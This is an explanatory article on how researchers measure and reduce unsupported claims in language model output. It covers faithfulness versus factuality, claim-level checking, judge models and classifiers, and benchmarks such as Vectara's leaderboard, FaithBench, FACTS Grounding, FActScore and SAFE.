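# Measuring and reducing unsupported claims in the output of language models

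## What counts as an unsupported claim

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text a fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. The text reads fluently whether or not its facts are right. Researchers call the unsupported parts hallucinations. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the original sentence. Its meaning shifted as it spread to summaries, answers from memory and the actions of software agents. A claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" therefore doesn't specify what the developer measured, a problem Liu and colleagues raise.

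The usual unit for counting is the *claim*, a single statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own. The *source* is whatever the reader checks it against, such as a supplied document, a cited web page or search results. An *unsupported claim* is one that the source contradicts or does not contain.

### Faithful to the source, true of the world

Take an invented case. A user gives a model this note from a town council and asks for a short history of the pool:

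> The Calder Street swimming pool opened in 1964 and has six lanes. The council closed it in March 2023 because the roof leaked. Repairs cost £2.1 million, and the pool reopened in May 2025.

The model answers:

> The Calder Street pool is 25 metres long and opened in 1964. The council closed it in March 2023 because of a leaking roof. It reopened in May 2024.

Suppose the note is accurate and the pool is 25 metres long, although the note does not give its length. The answer then contains five claims.

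| Claim | Checked against the note | Checked against the world |
|---|---|---|
| The pool opened in 1964 | supported | true |
| The council closed it in March 2023 | supported | true |
| The reason was a leaking roof | supported | true |
| The pool is 25 metres long | absent | true |
| It reopened in May 2024 | contradicted | false |

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the source supports an answer's claims. *Factuality* is the degree to which the claims are true of the world, whatever the source contains. *Precision*, the share of the answer's claims that the source supports, is 3 out of 5 here, or 60%. Factual accuracy is 4 out of 5, or 80%, because the pool's length is correct, although the note doesn't give it. *Coverage*, also called recall, is the share of the relevant facts that the answer states correctly. The note contains six relevant facts (the opening year, the lanes, the closing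 date, the reason, the cost and the reopening date), and the answer gets three of them right, so coverage is 50%.

Faithfulness and factuality can also come apart in the other direction. If the council had misprinted the opening year, a model that copied the misprint would be faithful and wrong. Liu and colleagues give the example of a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call that a hallucination, since it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might not. ("Faithfulness" has another use, in work such as *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), for whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, which is a different question.)

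The wrong reopening date and the unsourced length are different kinds of failure. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called errors that misrepresent material in the document "intrinsic" and additions from outside it "extrinsic". One of their systems, summarising an article about the contest for mayor of London, correctly added the year 2016, which the article did not mention. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions if they were true and improved the summary, though they noted that the field had no consensus on this. However, over 90% of the additions in their data were wrong. The proportion may be quite different for current systems, but a reader who has only the document still cannot tell which additions are correct.

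The labels have changed meaning, so "contradicting" and "adding" are less ambiguous. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with a model's training data. Under that definition, a falsehood the model learned from its training data does not count as a hallucination.

### From an answer to a percentage

Most tests of long answers follow a procedure that FActScore, a 2023 test of model-written biographies, helped to establish. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) describes one version. A language model splits the answer into claims, and a search retrieves documents on the question. A language model then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not supported by those documents. Precision is the share of claims labelled as supported.

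Errors can occur at each step, starting with how the answer is split into claims. If a checker treats "the council closed it in March 2023 because of a leaking roof" as one claim instead of two, the pool answer has four claims, two of them supported, and precision falls from 60% to 50% even though the text is the same. Errors are also easier to miss in larger units. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the checking model repeatedly treated a statement with several parts as a single unit and marked it as supported when there was evidence for only some of them.

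The evidence a claim is checked against matters just as much. Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of prompts, and "not supported" was the largest category for every model on every set, well ahead of "contradicted". On biographies, even the best model had only 14% of its claims supported. The other 86% will include both false claims and true ones that the retrieved pages omitted, like the length of the pool.

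Coverage is measured in the opposite direction, by starting from a list of facts and checking whether each appears in the answer. Jafari and colleagues extract this list from the retrieved documents and can weight each fact by its relevance and its importance to the topic. If the lanes and the repair cost counted half as much as the other four facts about the pool, coverage would rise from 50% to 60%. A fixed list doesn't work for some questions. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives the example of naming traditional dishes that use a certain ingredient, where two good answers may have no dish in common.

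Measuring precision alone favours answers that say little. An answer consisting only of "The pool opened in 1964" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of one sixth. The extreme case is *abstention*, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model refusing every question would score 100% on faithfulness. In its experiments, instructions not to make things up led one model to answer "Not mentioned" in some cases where the evidence was in the text it had been given.

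### Who does the checking

Human annotators are the usual standard, but they tend to judge a summary as a whole and can pass one that contains unsupported sentences. Most benchmarks assume a strict rule under which one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether annotators apply that rule. Five language models labeled every sentence in four collections of summaries, and the human verdict on each summary was compared with the result under the strict rule and with the average of the sentence labels. In two collections, the human verdicts were closer to the average for all five models' labels. In the other two, this was true for three of the five. Zhang, Feng and Zhou also reviewed a sample of 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and confirmed 61 as unsupported. An annotator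 in a hurry could pass an answer with an unsupported claim because most of the answer is right.

A trained classifier is a model, usually fairly small, that has learned from labelled pairs of texts to score whether one supports the other. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that classifiers such as MiniCheck and HHEM match large models at this task for a fraction of the cost. But they cannot recognise when a claim missing from the supporting text is true. For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues collected 900 answers to general-knowledge questions and had a person label each for factual correctness. A classifier then compared the same answers with the questions' short reference answers. It flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the person had judged correct. The classifier tested faithfulness to the reference answers,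 whereas the researchers wanted to measure factuality, and nearly any full sentence adds something to a reference answer of a few words.

A *judge model* is a general-purpose language model given written instructions to decide whether claims have support. Its accuracy can depend heavily on how those instructions are worded. When Valjakka and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a prompt built around faithfulness, it wrongly flagged 381 of those 499 answers. A prompt that told it to separate contradicted claims from those that merely lacked support cut the false alarms to 76, but the number of bad answers it missed rose from 4 to 47. With the same change, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 went from 84 false alarms to 54, so the two models had applied the vague first prompt very differently. Judge models do well on short answers that are clearly right or wrong. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026),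 GPT-5-mini agreed with a panel of five doctoral students on 99 of 100 trivia answers. They disagreed on a wrong, off-topic answer that contained "I don't know", which the judge counted as an abstention.

Developers tend to validate classifiers and model judges by measuring their agreement with people. If those people were averaging, as Zhang and colleagues found, a checker can score well by being lenient in the same places.

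### Inferences

The claims about the pool so far either restate the note or add to it, but many useful answers also draw conclusions. "The pool was shut for more than two years" appears nowhere in the note, but it follows from the dates. "The repairs fixed the roof" is a reasonable guess. "The council had neglected the building" might be true, but the note gives little evidence for it. A checker with only two labels has to set a cutoff somewhere along this range, and careful people will set it in different places.

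Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built *CogniBench*, a collection of labelled model answers that separates "factual statements", which rephrase the source, from "cognitive statements", which make inferences from it. They argue that earlier tests concentrated on factual statements and had no standard for cognitive ones. A checker can assess a rephrasing by comparing it with the source's wording, but assessing an inference also requires deciding how much evidence is enough. *CogniBench* borrows from the way lawyers assess evidence and defines different levels of faithfulness for inferences instead of a single pass mark.

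The reported rate of unsupported claims can depend heavily on how strictly support is defined. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, examined 11,943 claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. The share that the video did not support ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on how strict the judge model was. In one sample, the strictest judge, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted, which Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute to borderline cases of overstatement.

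### Why retrieval does not guarantee support

*Retrieval* means fetching documents or web pages and giving them to the model before or while it answers. Commonly, software splits a collection of texts into passages, finds those closest in meaning to the question, and gives them to the model with the question. The model can then use these passages as well as what it learned in training.

Searching the web before answering removes some errors. *Generating Medical Errors*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a test in which four of five models invented a significant proportion of the web addresses they cited for medical answers. The model that searched the web first did not have this problem. But a real address does not ensure that the page supports the claim. In a later round of the research, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant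 Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the pages it cited.

Models that are given source documents can still make unsupported claims, for several reasons. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, mentions passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer, documents that conflict, and the tendency of models to overlook material in the middle of a long text. Models also add details of their own. In the YouTube audit, the most common failures were overstatement and precise details missing from the video, which were both more common than outright contradictions. Users are unlikely to catch an unsupported percentage, partly because an exact figure makes a claim sound better sourced.

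Unsupported claims can enter at more points in more elaborate systems. "Deep research" tools divide the work of writing a report among several agents, each a language model with its own task. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked what each agent wrote against what it had received. Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled outputs. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62%. These figures include missing or incomplete citations as well as unsupported content.

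A citation that supports a claim may reveal little about where the claim came from. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) explains that a model can write an answer from memory and then attach whichever passage fits. A reader can still use that citation to check the claim, but it is not evidence that the model would have followed the passage if it had contradicted the model's memory.

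### Percentages of what

A *hallucination rate* is a published error rate whose denominator differs from test to test. The pool answer has a rate of 40% if we count unsupported claims, 20% if we count only contradictions, and 100% if we count answers containing any error. In the medical study, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support, but nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. Longer answers widen this gap because each extra claim is another chance for the answer to include an unsupported one.

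Abstention also complicates measurement, because the error rate depends on which questions are in the denominator. Bang and colleagues asked models short questions drawn from Wikipedia and divided each model's wrong answers by the number of questions it attempted. Their results also let us divide by the total number of questions or, as in the AA-Omniscience test, by the number the model either got wrong or declined to answer.

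| Wrong answers as a share of | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| questions attempted | 48% | 45% |
| all questions | 8% | 43% |
| questions without a correct answer | 9% | 91% |

Both models date from 2024, so their scores are now mainly useful for showing how the choice of measure changes the comparison. Of all the questions, Llama declined 83% and answered 9% correctly, while GPT-4o declined 4% and answered 53% correctly. The two are nearly equal by the first measure, but GPT-4o looks ten times worse by the last, even though it answered far more questions correctly.

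## Document summaries and Vectara's leaderboard

Faithfulness is convenient to measure in summaries because the checker has the whole source and the task requires no outside information. A 2020 study of BBC news summaries encountered many of the problems that later tests have had to deal with, including the public leaderboard that the software company Vectara has run since 2023.

### One-sentence news summaries

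Maynez and colleagues took 500 articles from XSum, a collection that pairs each BBC article with a one-sentence summary by its journalist. Four summarising systems of the time each wrote a sentence for every article, which made 2,500 summaries including the journalists' own. Three trained annotators read each summary beside its article and marked any words that the article did not support, ignoring how well the summary was written. A summary counted as unfaithful only if all three marked at least one word in common.

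Even on that cautious count, between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained unsupported material, as did 77% of the journalists' summaries. The "summary" in XSum is the introductory sentence that appeared above the article, and it often has details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. A system trained on 200,000 such pairs also learns to add details that aren't in the article it is given.

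The journalists and the systems differed more in the kind of error they made. About 7% of the journalists' sentences misrepresented something in the article, compared with 17% to 20% of the systems' summaries. Some of the journalists' cases were harmless. For example, a summary might say "President Obama" when the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting the two.

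Researchers at the time mostly scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. Maynez and colleagues give an example of a false summary that scored well. An article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and one system wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. The first name, party and result were all wrong, but the sentence scored 45.7 out of 100 for single-word overlap, higher than any system's average over the 500 articles.

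Across the sample, ROUGE scores had a rank correlation of at most 0.20 with the annotators' judgments of faithfulness. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the summaries in the same order, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. BERTScore, which compares words by meaning instead of spelling, reached 0.19. A score based on entailment, meaning whether one text implies another, reached 0.43, which is only moderate but more than twice as high as any of the word-matching scores.

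The method that did worst, at 0.04, used software to write questions from each summary and check whether the article gave the same answers. One system had written that a coal mine collapsed because of "the loss of a coal mine". The software generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, found "coal" in the article, and so counted the nonsensical sentence as consistent with the article.

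### How an entailment checker scores a summary

One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first would also have to accept the second. The checker in the 2020 study was a language model trained on a large collection of sentence pairs labeled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Given a new pair of texts, it produces a probability for each label. To check a summary, a program enters the source as the first text and the summary as the second, then uses the probability of entailment as the score.

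Suppose the source is the note about the Calder Street pool. For "It reopened in May 2024", a classifier might give 0.02 for entailment, 0.03 for neutral and 0.95 for contradiction. For "The pool is 25 metres long", it might give 0.04, 0.94 and 0.02. (These numbers are invented.) Both claims fail the check because their entailment scores are low. The high contradiction score indicates that the first claim contradicts the note, while the high neutral score indicates that the second adds to it.

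The classifier's scores are noisier in practice. It rated 20% of the journalists' sentences as contradicting their articles, but the annotators found misrepresentation in only 7%. One likely reason is that the classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences, but here it had to compare a sentence with an entire article.

Later checkers dealt with this by splitting up the texts. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) describe several in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation). SummaC, for example, scores pairs of sentences, one from the document and one from the summary, and then combines the scores. A simple way to do this is to take each summary sentence's best score against any sentence in the document and average the results.

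This can fail on claims that draw on more than one sentence. "The pool was shut for more than two years" follows from the note, but the closing date is in one sentence and the reopening date in another, so neither sentence entails it alone. AlignScore compares larger chunks of text, which should help. Averaging can also hide errors. If nine sentences score 0.97 and one scores 0.02, the summary still averages 0.875 and looks fine. Human annotators were lenient in much the same way in the study by Zhang, Feng and Zhou.

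Maynez and colleagues also used an entailment score to choose one of the four systems' summary sentences for each article. Of the chosen sentences, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system, but overlap with the journalists' wording fell slightly. They warned that a system could get an excellent score by copying out each document's first sentence, which the document always entails. They therefore recommended pairing entailment with a measure such as ROUGE that compares the summary with a human one.

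### Vectara's original test

Vectara sells software that answers questions from a company's own documents. Its *Cut the Bull Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* explains that Vectara tests summaries because answering from retrieved pages mostly means summarising them. A model's accuracy at summarising therefore gives an estimate of how accurate a retrieval system would be if its searches returned the right pages.

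The checker is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a small trained classifier that compares a summary with its article and gives a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of a model's summaries counted this way. A summary with one wrong date therefore counts as much as one that is mostly invented. Omissions do not raise the rate.

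For the original test, Vectara gave each model 1,000 documents, mostly from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, with a median length of about 217 words. In its prompt, Vectara told each model to stick to the passage and write a concise summary covering its core information. Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*, a copy of Vectara's project page from August 2025, reports that the scores used only the 831 documents that every model had summarised. At least one model had rejected each of the others because of content filters. Models therefore couldn't improve their hallucination rates by refusing difficult documents. A separate column gave each model's answer rate, the percentage of documents it had summarised.

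By August 2025 the leading scores were very low, with Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B first at 0.6% and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 1.5%. With 831 documents, a tenth of a percentage point is about one summary, so the top models were a few summaries apart. Vectara cited this clustering as one reason for building a new test.

### Longer and harder articles

The new test, which Vectara launched in late 2025, has more than 7,700 articles in fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology. Vectara classes 3,792 of them as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. One of the simpler texts is about panic attacks, and one of the more complex is a page from a chip's reference manual on how its pins select a boot mode. Some articles run to 32,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), or over 20,000 words.

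The prompt is also stricter. It tells the model to use only the information in the passage and adds "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Even a true and useful inference therefore breaks the instructions. The prompt also limits the summary to 20% of the original's length, asks for the same tone as the passage, and supplies a fixed sentence for the model to return if it cannot summarise the text.

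Vectara calculates the new rate over the articles that each model summarised, so refusals matter more than before. Its main chart includes only models that answered at least 95% of the time. Suppose a model answers 95% of the time and has a hallucination rate of 3%. If it refused only articles it would have got wrong, its rate without refusals would have been nearly 8%. This is the worst case, but it shows why readers need to see the answer rate alongside the hallucination rate.

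The table compares results from the original test, as of August 2025, with those Vectara published when it launched the new test. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both have a range of old scores, GPT-5 because Vectara tested it with different amounts of reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 because Vectara tested two versions of it.

| Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
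| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9% | over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.7% to 14.3% | over 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at launch. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest flagship, had a rate of 13.6%. These models have successors, and Vectara has kept updating the board, so the launch scores are more useful for comparing the two tests than for choosing a model today.

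The second test used harder articles, and the models did not get worse between the two. Vectara found that error rates rose with both the complexity and the length of the article. A longer article also allows a longer summary, which is more likely to contain an error even if each claim is equally reliable. If 1% of a model's claims were unsupported and the errors fell at random, about 5% of its five-claim summaries would contain an error, compared with about 18% of its twenty-claim summaries.

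Vectara also changed the prompt and updated the checker from HHEM-2.1 to HHEM-2.3, so the new articles may not explain all of the difference between the two columns. Tuning may also contribute to it, because the original documents were public and developers could have tuned their models on them, deliberately or not. Vectara keeps the new articles private.

### Why some small models beat flagship ones

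The new test's harder articles can explain why hallucination rates rose, but not why the models' ranking changed. On the original test, GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting had about half the hallucination rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On the new test, its rate was at least three times Flash-Lite's, although GPT-5 is generally much more capable.

Small models did surprisingly well on the original test too. Qwen3-0.6B has only 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), but Ecosyste.ms lists its hallucination rate as 3.7%, lower than the 4.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Small size alone doesn't produce a low rate, though. Qwen2.5-0.5B, an older model of nearly the same size from the same developer, had a rate of 25.2%, and Falcon-7B, which is more than ten times larger, had 29.9%.

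One plausible explanation is that less capable models stay closer to the source's wording because they are worse at rephrasing it. Stronger models combine points from different paragraphs and reword them, which usually makes for a better summary but gives them more chances to make mistakes. *FEQA* (2020) found that summarisers made factual errors more often as their sentences departed further from the source's wording, while systems that copied sentences were largely faithful. The 20% limit prevents models from copying a whole article, but they can still copy its main sentences.

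Vectara draws attention to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because several had rates above 10%. Such a model might well draw a conclusion that the passage doesn't state, which the new prompt forbids. The original test, which used short news articles, gives only mixed support for this idea. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. But GPT-5's rate fell from 4.9% to 1.4% when it did more reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed, from 4.4% to 4.5%.

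Summary length doesn't explain much of the difference in error rates either. On the original test, Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 107 words per summary and had a higher error rate than Qwen3-0.6B, which averaged 65. But GPT-5 at its high setting averaged 96 words and had one of the lowest rates.

Larger models also know more, so they can add more true background, such as a politician's full title, which a strict checker will mark as unsupported. Someone would have to read and judge each flagged summary to find out how much of a flagship model's score comes from these additions.

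### Testing the checkers

FaithBench, which Vectara's researchers built with others, does this for an earlier set of models. It contains ten models' summaries of 75 articles. The models come from eight families and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. People marked the unsupported parts and gave each one of three labels. "Unwanted" parts contradicted the article or had no support, "benign" parts were absent from the article but supported by general knowledge, and "questionable" parts were hard to classify.

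FaithBench uses the articles from Vectara's original test whose summaries automatic checkers had disagreed about most. This makes it a hard test for checkers but a poor measure of how often models make mistakes. Annotators labelled 396 of its 750 summaries as unwanted, 67 as questionable and 84 as benign, and found the remaining 203 consistent with their articles.

Tamber and colleagues tested a range of checkers on FaithBench and three other collections. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries that a checker passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags. Random guessing gives 50%. HHEM-2.1-Open, the public version of Vectara's classifier, averaged 65.8% over the four collections when it checked whole summaries. GPT-4o scored highest, at 77.4%, with one of the three prompts they tried.

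HHEM-2.1-Open scored 52.6% on FaithBench, barely better than guessing, partly because the articles were chosen based on disagreements among checkers that included HHEM. Its score rose to 66.7% when another model first split the summaries into separate claims. On meeting summaries, though, splitting lowered its score from 69.4% to 60.9%.

These results also suggest that the errors to worry about on the original leaderboard are unfaithful summaries that HHEM failed to flag. If HHEM flagged only 0.6% of a model's summaries, it cannot have wrongly flagged many. But it is unknown how many unfaithful summaries it missed, and whether it missed more for some models than for others.

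Tamber and colleagues propose FaithJudge as a replacement, which provides a judge model with human-labelled examples. To assess a summary, the judge is given the article, other models' summaries of it, and annotators' notes on which parts of those summaries were unsupported and why. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84%, compared with at most 68.8% without the examples.

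| Human label | Summaries | FaithJudge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 (13%) |

FaithJudge still missed 74 of the unwanted cases, and it handled benign ones inconsistently. When Tamber and colleagues gave the judge "benign" as a third option, it chose that label for only 10 of the 84 benign cases. People also disagreed about benign and questionable additions, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may reflect unclear labels. Tamber and colleagues also noticed some outright errors in the human labels.

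Checker errors can change the ranking. Tamber and colleagues compared ten models, which make 45 pairs, and counted how many pairs each checker put in the opposite order from the human labels. Vectara's original leaderboard reversed 16 pairs, while FaithJudge reversed six. The comparison favours FaithJudge because it had labelled examples for the same articles. Still, a ranking that reverses about a third of the pairs is weak evidence for preferring a model that scores slightly better.

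The need for labelled examples is also FaithJudge's main limitation. It can rank a new model on articles that people have already annotated, but a company that wants to check a summary of a new document needs a checker that works without examples. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) argue that few existing tests of such checkers use long retrieved documents, partly because length makes human annotation difficult, and that none provides realistic errors in its labels.

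Errors in the labels matter because developers often train and test checkers on labels from hurried annotators or from other models. Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+, a collection with longer documents than earlier ones and carefully checked human labels. They also released three altered sets of labels, in which some examples are more likely to be mislabelled than others, as happens with real annotators. Popular checkers fell well short of the best possible performance, and the faulty labels made them worse. A plain judge model was competitive with more specialised methods, so developers should probably try one before building anything elaborate.

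### Vectara's commercial interest

Vectara sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both. It benefits when customers believe that hallucinations are common and that HHEM is good at finding them. Vectara has also ranked its own product, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which was fifth on the original leaderboard in August 2025 with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. That result deserves more caution than the others because Vectara was evaluating its own product on a test it had designed and scored with its own classifier.

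Vectara has a less obvious reason to favour Google over OpenAI, or a small model over a large one. Most of the FaithJudge researchers worked at Vectara, and they published evidence that its leaderboard often disagreed with human labels. Vectara could have withheld that evidence to protect HHEM's reputation. Its commercial interest probably affects the choice of task and the definition of an error more than the ranking of other companies' models.

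Outsiders have little means of checking, however. For the original test, Vectara released the documents and the models' summaries, and anyone could run HHEM-2.1-Open on them. (Vectara's own accounts differ on whether the leaderboard used this version or the commercial one.) The software agency DEV.co notes in *hallucination-leaderboard* that, for the new test, the articles are private and HHEM-2.3 is a closed commercial product. Keeping the articles private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but nobody outside Vectara can examine a surprising score, such as Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6%, by reading the summaries behind it. DEV.co advises companies to treat the ranking as a starting point and to test models on their own documents.

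### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding leaderboard also tests whether models stay faithful to a long document, but it uses judge models instead of a trained classifier. The original panel consisted of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's own Gemini 1.5 Pro. A judge may favour answers from its own model family, and using judges from three competing companies makes this less likely to decide the result. This is particularly useful when the company running the test also has models in it.

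Tamber and colleagues looked for that kind of bias in FaithJudge and found little sign of it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as judge, flagged 31 of its own responses and 29 of o3-mini's, so it ranked o3-mini first. The o3-mini judge ranked Gemini first. Using a panel of judges did not always improve accuracy, since a majority vote can outweigh one judge's mistakes but can also overrule the best judge. On FaithBench, a majority vote of four models including o3-mini scored 80.2%, below the 84% o3-mini scored alone.

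FACTS Grounding also disqualifies answers that do not meet the user's request, even if the document supports every claim. This addresses the loophole Maynez and colleagues pointed out. If a user asks why the Calder Street pool closed and the model replies only that it opened in 1964, an entailment checker would pass the reply, but FACTS Grounding would disqualify it.

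## Checking long answers claim by claim: FActScore and SAFE

A request for a biography or an explanation usually comes without a source document, so a checker has to find its own evidence. Two tests, FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024), established the usual way to do this. OpenAI still used their questions in 2025, with a much stronger model as the checker.

### Biographies checked against Wikipedia

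Scoring a long answer sentence by sentence works badly when sentences are partly right. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each answer into "atomic facts", short claims that each contain one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 atomic facts.

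Min and colleagues chose biographies because the facts of a person's life are mostly specific and not matters of opinion. They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from famous to obscure, and had three systems write a biography of each person. Perplexity searched the web, while InstructGPT and ChatGPT did not. A model listed the atomic facts in each biography, and freelancers corrected the list. Others then used English Wikipedia to label each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request. When two people labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system.

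The score for one answer is a form of precision:

> FActScore = supported facts ÷ all facts in the answer

A model's overall score is the average over the answers it gave, leaving out the people it declined to write about.

| System | Requests declined | Facts per answer | Not supported | Irrelevant | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.5% | 26 | 43% | 14% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 14.2% | 35 | 32% | 10% | 58.3% |
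| Perplexity | 9.3% | 41 | 12% | 16% | 71.5% |

Irrelevant facts count against the score, so Perplexity's 71.5% does not mean that more than a quarter of its facts were false. Perplexity often copied search results that had little to do with the person. The label "not supported" also covers several problems. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts and found that 13 contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were details that Wikipedia would probably have mentioned if they were true, and three were annotators' mistakes.

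The scores depended heavily on how well known the person was. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training data to 16% for those mentioned least. Perplexity's score dropped by about half, even though it could look people up. All three systems made more errors towards the end of an answer.

Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each fact is true. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. These close scores overstate how accurately the method labels individual facts, because facts wrongly marked true offset facts wrongly marked false in the average. Labelling facts at random would have come within 8 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 9 for ChatGPT.

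Min and colleagues used the automatic version to compare 12 models on biographies of 500 new people. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4's biographies averaged 61 facts and ChatGPT's averaged 37. The extra facts do not raise a model's FActScore. They recommended publishing the number of facts and the refusal rate beside the score, and left measuring coverage to later work.

### From Wikipedia to web search

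In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere extended the method beyond biographies. They had GPT-4 write LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, as the technology news site The Decoder reports. Some ask about particular people, places or other objects, and some about broad concepts. To check the answers, the researchers built the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), in which a language model follows four steps:

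1. It splits the answer into claims.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone. "It reopened in May 2024" becomes "The Calder Street pool reopened in May 2024".
3. It drops claims that are not relevant to the question.
4. It searches Google several times for each remaining claim, choosing each query in light of the earlier results, and then decides whether the results support the claim.

The third step prevents irrelevant claims from lowering the score, which they do in FActScore. The fourth step lets SAFE check facts that Wikipedia omits.

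### Combining precision with length

The researchers also introduced F1@K, a score that penalises very short answers. Nobody can list every fact that a good answer to an open question should contain, so F1@K uses a target number of supported claims, K, in place of a list. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it in terms of S, the number of supported claims in an answer, and N, the number of unsupported ones:

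- precision = S ÷ (S + N)
- recall@K = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K ÷ (precision + recall@K), or 0 if the answer has no supported claims

The last formula is the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average is.

Suppose a cautious answer makes 10 claims, all supported, and a long answer makes 80, of which 60 are supported. Their precision is 1 and 0.75, respectively. If K is 50, the cautious answer has a recall of 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2, and an F1@50 of 2 × 1 × 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 0.33. The long answer has more than 50 supported claims, so its recall is 1 and its F1@50 is 2 × 0.75 × 1 ÷ 1.75, or 0.86.

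| Target (K) | Cautious answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

The choice of K therefore determines which answer scores higher. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) set it to the median number of claims that models made in answers of the same kind. *FactAlign* (2024) used 100 and, following SAFE, added to each prompt a request for as many details and examples as possible. Favouring detail makes sense for an encyclopaedia article, but a user who wants to know when a pool opens would prefer the cautious answer.

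Recall@K also doesn't depend on which facts the answer includes, so sixty supported claims about a queen's childhood count as much as sixty about her whole reign. Jafari and colleagues address this by retrieving a list of relevant facts for each question, which works if the retrieved documents contain the important facts.

### SAFE and the human raters

The researchers tested SAFE on 16,011 facts that human raters had already labelled for FActScore. SAFE gave the same label as the raters for 72% of them. They then examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76 and the raters right in 19. SAFE used only GPT-3.5 and cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the human raters.

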